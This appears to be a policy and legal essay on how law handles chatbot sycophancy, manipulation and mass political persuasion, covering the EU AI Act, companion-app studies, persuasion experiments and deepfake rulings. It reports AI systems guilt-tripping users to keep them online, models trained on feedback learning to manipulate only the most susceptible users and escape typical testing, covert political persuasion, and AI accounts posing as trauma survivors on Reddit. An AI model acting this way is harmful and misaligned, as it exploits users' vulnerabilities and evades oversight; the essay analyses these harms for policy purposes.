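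These laws would have done little for Brooks. During 300 hours of conversation, New York's rule might have produced about 100 reminders that ChatGPT was not human, but Brooks already knew that and needed someone to tell him that his mathematics was wrong.

### One reply in four settings

Suppose a chatbot writes, "You see this more clearly than the people around you. Trust yourself." It sends these words to a child who has been self-harming and says her parents wouldn't understand, to a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, and to Ruth, the baker, when her accountant questions the lease. The child injures herself again, the man has a breakdown and Ruth loses $90,000. Over a year, the chatbot also sends the same words to millions of people who wanted a second opinion on something ordinary, and they come away slightly surer of themselves without noticing anything.

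| Setting | Negligence or product liability | Consumer protection | Public nuisance | Companion-chatbot law | Criminal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child who self-harms | Strong; physical injury, though the company will dispute the cause | Strong if the company advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers | Arguable if many children are affected | Applies if the chatbot counts as a companion and its operator had no crisis plan | Possible only if the chatbot encouraged the harm and someone at the company was at least reckless |
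| Adult with delusions | Arguable; psychiatric injury, but the company may blame an existing illness | Arguable, especially if the user paid for a subscription | Arguable with evidence of many similar cases | Little help unless the user was suicidal | Very weak |
| Adult who makes a bad investment | Weak; the loss is purely financial | Arguable for a personal purchase; harder for Ruth, who bought the app for her business | Very weak | None | None |
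| Millions made slightly more certain | None; no one has a cognisable injury | Weak without a specific promise, such as "objective advice" | Weak; a state would have to prove harm to a shared public right | None | None |

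## Manipulation

Unlike sycophancy, manipulation has a specific law against it. Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people (point a) or exploit vulnerable groups (point b) in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and carry the Act's highest fines. In the 22 months since, no authority appears to have announced a case under either.

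Suppose Daniel, an adult who lives alone, talks to a companion app most evenings. At eleven he types that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies, "Already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back." Daniel feels guilty and stays for another 40 minutes.

### Daniel's case under the ban

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind the courts, list four conditions that an authority would have to establish under point (a). *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, from Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, divides the same text into six. Either way, an authority must establish all of them to win the case. The easiest to establish is that a company put the system on the market, put it into service or used it, which the app's maker plainly did.

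The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. Daniel can read the message, so it isn't subliminal. It could be deceptive, because nobody is actually sitting in the dark, though the company would answer that Daniel knows he is talking to software. "Purposefully manipulative" fits best, because the European Commission interprets it to include techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, even when the person notices them but can't resist.

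Under the Commission's reading, the ban can apply without proof that someone at the company wanted to manipulate Daniel, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it. A system can fall under the ban if it learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation led users to rate it more highly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. This removes the need to prove intent, which defeats most criminal theories about chatbots.

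Training on ratings can produce this behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to influence, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer that tested such a model on a few typical users could easily miss the problem. The Commission would excuse "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions, so the developer could still argue that it had tested the model properly.

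The third condition is that the technique materially distorts behaviour, which means it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Without the message, Daniel would have gone to bed, but it's less clear that the message impaired his ability to decide. He knew the time and that he had work in the morning, and he may have chosen to stay up to be kind to the chatbot. The Commission excludes minor influence, and one late night probably counts as minor. The authority would have a much better argument if the chatbot did this every evening until Daniel found it hard to log off.

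The last requirement is that significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. An authority can consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. These are close to the usual measures of severity, so the law made for manipulation gives severity more weight than most of the older laws do, but this also makes it harder to use. For example, Daniel has lost 40 minutes of sleep, and the Commission regards short, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often.

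The Commission uses companion apps as examples of both what the ban covers and what it does not. An app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, can cause significant harm. An app whose human manner merely makes people more engaged falls outside the ban, provided it uses no other manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps could send similar messages, and an authority might not know which kind it had until somebody had been badly hurt.

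Small harms to many people are a particular problem. If a guilt-inducing message keeps a million users on an app ten minutes longer each night, that adds up to about 19 years of human time per night. The Commission accepts that the number of people affected is relevant, but it wants the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". The FTC, by contrast, can add small harms together under its unfairness test.

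Point (b) would be more useful if Daniel were 15. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a system that imitates human emotion with children, encourages unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they stay. The message Daniel received closely matches this example. The authority would still need to show that significant harm was likely, but the Commission recommends caution in doubtful cases involving vulnerable groups.

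An adult's loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely. The Commission says that point (a) may cover exploiting it. So loneliness, the trait that makes people most likely to want a companion app, gives them no extra protection unless they are also young, disabled or, for example, very poor.

### 1,200 goodbyes

Pleas like the one Daniel received are common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some datasets. People who are more attached to a chatbot may therefore give it more chances to plead.

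The researchers then tested six popular companion apps by holding conversations of four exchanges and then saying goodbye. They looked for six tactics in the replies, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The apps used at least one of these tactics in response to 37% of 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, although De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells". The apps' replies were real, but people who have used an app for months might get different ones.

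In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with ordinary replies. Most people who get an ordinary reply probably leave at once, so the multiple is large partly because the baseline is low. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

An authority could use this to show that the tactic changes behaviour, and that users aren't staying just because they like the conversation. The company could reply that someone who stays to complain is still exercising judgement. The experiments are good evidence for the technique and fairly good evidence for the distortion, but almost no evidence for significant harm, because they measured time and messages rather than damage to health.

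The final experiment gives companies a reason to stop manipulating users even if nobody sues them. Participants who received manipulative replies were more inclined to leave the app for good and to criticise it to others, and they saw the company as more exposed to legal liability. Needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A company that measures only session length would see users staying longer but miss these effects.

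### Manipulation and persuasion

Philosophers have tried for decades to define manipulation, and Daniel's case causes trouble for each of the main accounts.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. This does not fit the chatbot's message to Daniel well, because the message appeals to loneliness, which would be a good reason to stay if a lonely friend asked him to. The account also covers plenty of harmless influence, such as pleasant music in a café. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits a covert advertisement better than it fits guilt, which often works even when the target can see what is going on.

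Others describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers the chatbot, but also a sister who nags Daniel about seeing a doctor. Michael Klenk proposed in 2022 that a manipulator is careless about whether the influence helps the other person see good reasons.

Klenk's account is promising for AI, since training a model to lengthen conversations does not in itself favour messages that help Daniel decide well. But the account would also classify many advertisers as manipulators, and an authority applying it would need to examine how the company trained the model.

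The AI Act had to address the same problem. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 covered only subliminal techniques, which would have left out Daniel's message. The final text is broader, and it keeps ordinary persuasion legal mainly through its requirement of significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal messages to help people stop smoking. The technique is about as covert as possible, but the ban doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't likely to do significant harm.

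The European Commission describes persuasion as open, accurate and respectful of a person's choices, and manipulation as mostly covert and often for the manipulator's benefit. A company that complies with other laws on transparency and fairness is less likely to count as manipulative. This guidance is sensible for a company designing a product, but it's of limited help in classifying a message that is open, emotional and profitable.

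A vague definition matters more when the fine is large. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest penalties, and courts would probably insist on this anyway. A law could instead ban a specific act, such as a chatbot continuing to talk after a user asks to leave. An authority could then prove a breach from one transcript, without defining manipulation or measuring the harm to the user. But a company can invent a tactic that the law doesn't list.

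### Which authority could bring a case

Three kinds of authority enforce Article 5, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most of the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. If ChatGPT pleaded with Daniel, the case would go to the AI Office, but it would go to a national authority if a small company had built the app on another company's model.

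Anyone with grounds to think a company broke the Act can complain, and the AI Office has opened a separate channel for whistleblowers. That channel may be more useful in manipulation cases, because an employee may know that the company tested several goodbye messages and kept the one that held people longest, while Daniel sees only the message he got. Even a successful complaint wouldn't bring him compensation, since the Act provides for fines and orders but not damages.

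Denmark was the first EU country to pass a law setting up enforcement of the Act, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) is responsible for both manipulation bans, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced its first completed inspections on prohibited practices, which included telemarketing firms, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*. The agency also enforces the ban on reading employees' emotions at work, which seems a likelier concern in a call centre than a chatbot that uses emotional appeals to keep customers.

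Even Denmark's arrangements may have gaps. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that people had no national route for complaints and that Denmark had not yet named a supervisor. This seems to conflict with the 2025 law, unless the newspaper meant the new rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. In Italy, a law of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority under the Act, although the country's data protection authority has the most experience with companion chatbots.

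The lack of cases is partly due to the bans being new. Countries had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and the AI Office began enforcing its share only in August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office. Those people have other work, including investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other organisations.

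The delay in enforcing the bans doesn't show that they are useless. Data protection authorities also took a while to bring large cases after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. But an office with a few dozen investigators will probably pursue a documented break-in before an AI system that manipulates a lonely man into staying up late, partly because the manipulation case requires proof of significant harm.

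### What authorities have used instead

Authorities have acted against manipulative products for years under other laws. Apart from the suits in which states describe sycophancy as a manipulative design, most of these cases concern personal data, buttons or billing.

| Case | Legal ground | Finding or allegation | Sum | What the legal ground left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, Italy, 2025 | Data protection | Inadequate legal basis, privacy information and age checks | €5 million | What the chatbot said to keep people attached |
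| Epic Games, Netherlands, 2024 | Unfair commercial practices | Pressed children to buy items in *Fortnite* and used misleading countdown timers | €1.125 million | Pressure to keep playing |
| X, European Commission, 2025 | Digital Services Act | Sold "verified" badges that misled users, and broke two transparency rules | €120 million for all three | Emotional pressure in private conversations |
| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Ban on unfair practices | Allegedly arranged buttons so that players bought things by accident | $245 million in refunds | Pressure that costs time but no money |
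| Amazon, US, 2025 | Online subscription law and Section 5 of the FTC Act | Allegedly enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult | $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for customers | Pressure to stay that doesn't lead to a charge |

The Replika case comes closest to Daniel's. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that Italy's authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, over its age checks, its legal basis for using people's data and how it explained that use. When the authority first blocked the app from processing Italian users' data, in February 2023, it warned that a chatbot designed to affect people's moods could endanger children and emotionally fragile adults. But it could impose the fine without deciding whether Replika had manipulated anyone. If Luka had checked ages, found a valid legal basis and written a clear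 privacy notice, the chatbot could have begged adults to stay without breaching the rules behind the fine.

The Italian authority judged Replika as it stood in February 2023, two years before the AI Act's manipulation bans took effect. It couldn't have used those bans, so its decision doesn't show that Italy preferred data protection law to the AI Act.

Under this pressure, Replika also restricted its romantic features that same month, and Mills writes that users felt genuine grief. An authority acting on Article 5 would face the same problem, because ordering a company to make a chatbot less affectionate can hurt people who are already attached to it.

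In the United States, three organisations sent the FTC a complaint about Luka in January 2025. They alleged deceptive marketing, including fake testimonials, and manipulative attempts to sell upgrades by exploiting users' emotional attachment. Fake testimonials are a familiar wrong in consumer law, but the claim about emotional attachment would be new. The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case on either. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but Luka wasn't one of them.

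American law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to give customers a simple way to stop the charges. In the Amazon case, the FTC said that employees called the process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. If Daniel's app charged him monthly and sent him pleading messages when he tried to cancel, the FTC could argue that cancelling was no longer simple. That law wouldn't help him if the chatbot sent the same messages when he tried to log off at bedtime, because he wouldn't be trying to stop a charge.

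European consumer law could cover the bedtime message more easily than the ban written for AI. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" he would not otherwise have taken. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. As the Commission acknowledges, consumer law does not require significant harm, but an authority would still have to show that the guilt significantly impaired Daniel's freedom of choice.

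The Digital Services Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so the ban generally doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot. The Act places broader duties on the largest platforms. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached these duties through addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. This is the closest European enforcement has come to treating lost time as a harm in itself.

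### China's exit rule

China has chosen to ban specific acts. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft forbade providers from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, or designing services to control users' minds or make them dependent. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required emotional companion services to offer an easy way out, stop promptly when the user asks to leave and not obstruct the exit, which fits Daniel's case almost exactly.

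The regulator and four other agencies issued the final measures in April 2026. The measures kept the exit rule and took effect on 15 July. An official who saw Daniel's conversation could probably find a breach quickly. The ban on emotional traps is as vague as anything in the AI Act, and a Chinese regulator has more freedom than a European one to decide what it means, but the exit rule doesn't depend on that kind of judgement.

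The regulator doesn't seem to have announced a penalty under the measures yet. The best-known Chinese case over a companion app was brought under a much older law. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sent two developers of an app called Alien Chat to prison, one of them for four years, for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. The charge concerned sexual conversations and did not depend on whether the chatbot had manipulated its users.

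### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also addresses manipulation before anyone is hurt, through a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always consider, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the code agrees to evaluate its models for each risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable and report to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

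This could be easier to enforce than Article 5, because the AI Office would only have to show that a developer failed to assess the risk properly. It wouldn't have to prove that there was a victim, a distorted decision or significant harm. The maximum fine is less than half as large, but it is still a lot of money for a big company.

The duty wouldn't cover every companion app, because many run on smaller models. The code also defines harmful manipulation with elections and public life in mind, and refers to distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A model that sends pleas to lonely people one at a time fits that description only if the AI Office counts them together as a large population.

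## Persuasion at scale

The maker of a popular chatbot could nudge the opinions of millions of people without upsetting any of them. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this might work. In one, AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders when it argued openly, but in the other, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had very little effect.

### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

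| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

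Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. A ban on false statements would therefore miss much of the effect, as it would with sycophancy.

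In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also become undetectable within about four and a half months.

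Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers to talk to strangers in writing, which isn't how canvassers usually work. Few people would sit through 14 minutes of argument about policy unpaid. But the results fit other research. PsyPost describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

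### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to recreate ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

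The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable and a tenth the size of the open one.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. People who did see it raise the subject changed their minds only slightly. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it.

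Part of the tenfold difference comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had seen their last covert argument weeks before the final survey. If the open effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up did, about a seventh of it would remain after several months, close to the size of the covert effect.

The experiment could also understate what a determined company might do. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a restrained instruction and didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Changing anyone's mind about abortion with a chatbot would probably be harder.

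### What one point is worth

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum on basic income, and a chatbot that reaches all of them raises the yes vote by one percentage point. Then 100,000 people switch from no to yes, and the gap changes by 200,000 votes. This could reverse any no result closer than 51% to 49%. A one-point shift wouldn't have changed the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%.

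But that assumes everyone uses the same chatbot. It also assumes that everyone is available to be converted. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, while a company campaigning for yes could win over only people who weren't already voting yes. A more realistic sum is

votes switched = voters × share using the chatbot × share not already on its side × shift.

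If 30% of voters use the chatbot and half of the electorate is already in favour, 10,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 15,000 votes switch sides, which changes the gap by 30,000. This estimate still assumes that survey answers turn into votes, the effect lasts until polling day, and no rival campaign responds. A shift of that size would matter only in a very close contest, such as Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

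Nobody could identify the 15,000 people afterwards, including the people themselves.

### Looking for a law that fits

If a company did this in an American state, and everything its chatbot wrote was either true or an opinion, a voter who changed sides would have lost nothing a court would compensate. The voter might be glad to have heard the arguments.

Election law mostly deals with money, bribery, intimidation and lies about how to vote. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), companies have been free to spend as much as they like on political advocacy that they don't coordinate with a candidate. They may have to report the spending, but adding a sentence to a chatbot's instructions costs almost nothing. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the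 states, which leaves campaigns and developers with "outdated rules written for other problems".

Foreign-influence law depends on who is behind the message. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign government or another foreign principal. If a foreign government had asked for the change to the chatbot, prosecutors might have a good case. An American company acting on its own initiative could publish the same words without registering.

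Rules on political advertising don't help much either. The federal disclaimer rule for online advertisements covers messages that someone pays to place on another person's site or app, but here the company is using its own product.

Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law could apply to fake accounts on social media, but people who open a chatbot already know what it is. Telling people that an AI wrote a message may also make little difference to how much it persuades them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions by almost ten points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert.

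The FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed objectives is probably the closest fit, though the company could satisfy much of it by announcing that its chatbot favours basic income.

### The Zurich experiment

In 2025, University of Zurich researchers were caught using AI accounts to covertly try to persuade people on Reddit. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. Users gave 137 awards, called deltas, to comments that had changed their view.

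The accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reports that the models' instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent, and that a draft of the findings described the comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That estimate is hard to trust without the full study, and some of the effect may have come from fabricated histories of trauma.

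The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the university said the committee's decisions were "not legally binding". Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and pointed to the site's user agreement. No public lawsuit seems to have followed.

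So the main consequences came from a university, a website's terms and public anger. A company that ran the same test on its own chatbot would answer to no university and would write its own terms of use. American rules on informed consent mainly cover federally funded research and research that supports an application for a medical product. They generally don't cover businesses testing two versions of a product on their customers. Research ethics therefore restricts the people most likely to publish their findings much more than those with the largest audience.

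### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

A new state law to fill this gap would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts have been considering how far states can go in restricting election deepfakes, which ought to be easier to regulate than honest persuasion because they show people doing things they never did.

Hawaii passed one of the broader laws in 2024. It banned people from distributing realistic fake images, audio or video during an election season in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or "changing the voting behavior of voters". A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued together with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor.

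In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs. Hawaii's law singled out speech about candidates and ballot questions, so Park applied strict scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling interest and the state has no less restrictive way to serve it. Park accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that Hawaii could have corrected false images publicly or taught people to recognise them, and that it hadn't shown its existing laws were inadequate.

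Hawaii's law let people avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but if an image contained other text, the disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest text there. Park quoted an earlier ruling that a required disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke".

The judge also compared the law with fraud and defamation, two kinds of false speech that states have long been allowed to punish. Both typically require actual harm, whereas Hawaii's law required only a risk of it. For political speech, the Constitution favours the older categories, because a state has to justify any new one, partly by showing that existing laws don't work. The severity of the threat helps justify a new category but isn't enough on its own.

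Laws in other states have had mixed results in court. Judge John Mendez struck down two Californian laws in August 2025. One would have required platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The other allowed lawsuits against people who shared deceptive election content, and Mendez, like Park, accepted the state's aim but not its method (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). A narrower order in Montana protects one political committee and its organiser (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Minnesota's criminal law on election deepfakes survived an early challenge in February 2026, but the appeals court decided only that the lower court had been entitled to refuse an emergency order (MLex, *Minn. legislator, content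 creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*, 2026).

A law against covert persuasion would be harder to defend than any of these. Hawaii's law refers to changing voters' behaviour, which every campaign tries to do, so it would cover all campaigns if it were not limited to fake images.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, as the early ruling in Megan Garcia's case showed. But a company that deliberately tells its model to support a policy has a better claim to be expressing a view than one whose model flatters people by accident. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can count as expression. The more deliberate the persuasion, the stronger the company's constitutional defence may be, whereas in most criminal cases evidence of intent helps the prosecution.

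### Europe and South Korea

The EU has more laws that could apply. Its regulation on political advertising, in force since October 2025, requires advertisements to carry labels that identify the sponsor, and it limits the use of personal data for targeting. It covers messages designed to influence a vote, including some that an organisation produces in-house, so it could reach a company that uses its own chatbot to campaign. The company would argue that the chatbot's answers are editorial content, which the regulation mostly exempts unless someone pays for it. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation.

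The AI Act also classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence how people vote. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, such a system would need risk management and human oversight, but it would not be banned. An authority would also have to show that a general-purpose chatbot had this purpose, and the company would be unlikely to state it in the manual.

South Korea has gone further on deepfakes. Since January 2024, it has banned realistic AI-generated images, audio and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Labelling the material as AI-generated is no defence during that period. An American court would almost certainly strike down such a law. Even South Korea's ban covers only fakes that look or sound real, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that argues in plain text.

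### Two views of the gap

Some people think the gap leaves a serious political harm unregulated. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could shift to the companies that build the most persuasive models, because those companies decide which positions the models argue for. This could happen even if everyone had equal access to the models. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The episode was too clumsy to persuade many people, but it showed that a chatbot used by millions can suddenly start promoting a political claim. AI companies also have obvious interests of their own, including in how governments regulate AI.

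The opposing view is that a state that can punish effective persuasion is more dangerous than the persuasion itself. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the Hawaii ruling as a defence of satire against an overly broad law. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, goes further in an article by the journalist Ashley Belanger, arguing that government regulation isn't an appropriate answer to deepfakes.

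The best evidence for this view may be a footnote in the Hawaii judgment. Park observed that no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them, so a law that looked neutral would in practice punish criticism. Officials have the same incentive to act only against speech that hurts them. China already requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", which gives its regulators legal grounds to act against almost any political argument a chatbot might make. A persuasion law in a democracy would be milder, but the people enforcing it would still have this incentive because they need to win elections.

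Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. A ban on persuasive AI would remove that benefit too.

On present evidence, the case for a broad ban is weak. Covert persuasion did very little in the one long trial of it, in which the chatbot seldom found an opening. The large effects came from conversations that people knew were about politics, and such conversations are still uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, weeks before a national election, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But the share could grow as people get used to asking, and anyone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it an opening to persuade them.

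Disclosure is a more promising option than a ban. A state could require developers to publish any political instructions they give their models, without having to decide which opinions are acceptable. Judges may also be more tolerant of such rules. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a court refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, although xAI has appealed. But political instructions are closer to editorial policy than a list of datasets is, so a company would have a stronger objection to publishing them.

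Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. This would have caught Grok quickly. It would work less well against a chatbot like the one in their experiment, which chose its side according to what each user already believed. An auditor with a new account might see nothing unusual, and would need either access to the company's instructions to the chatbot or many volunteers willing to share their conversations.

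## What AI companies spend safety effort on

An AI company can test and fix its models for harms that no court has ever penalised, but this takes engineers away from other work. If the company expects to be held liable for only some harms, it has a reason to work harder on those, even when they are less severe. Enforcement could then affect how companies build AI models well beyond the few cases that reach a judge.

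### Dividing a safety budget

Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to divide between voice-cloning fraud and sycophancy. If it does nothing, the fraud causes 100 units of harm a year and the sycophancy causes 400. These numbers are invented. Effort e reduces a harm H to

H / (1 + e),

so the first unit of effort halves the harm and each later unit achieves less.

Total harm is lowest when moving a little effort from one problem to the other would not change it. Extra effort reduces harm at the rate H/(1 + e)², and this rate is the same for both problems when 1 + e is proportional to the square root of H. The square root of 400 is twice that of 100, so 1 + e should be twice as large for sycophancy as for fraud. Dividing the 10 units of effort this way puts 3 on fraud and 7 on sycophancy, which leaves 100/4 + 400/8 = 75 units of harm.

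The company counts only the share q of each harm that it expects to pay for, so it makes 1 + e proportional to the square root of qH. Suppose fraud causes 100 units of harm and sycophancy causes 400. The company expects to pay for 64% of the fraud, because the law on fraud is clear, but only 1% of the sycophancy. It treats them as if they caused 64 and 4 units of harm, and spends most of its budget on fraud, even though sycophancy causes more harm.

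| Who decides | Effort on fraud | Effort on sycophancy | Harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 3 | 7 | 75 |
| Company that expects to pay for 64% of the fraud and 1% of the sycophancy | 8.6 | 1.4 | 177 |
| Company that expects to pay for 64% of the fraud and 4% of the sycophancy | 7 | 3 | 112.5 |

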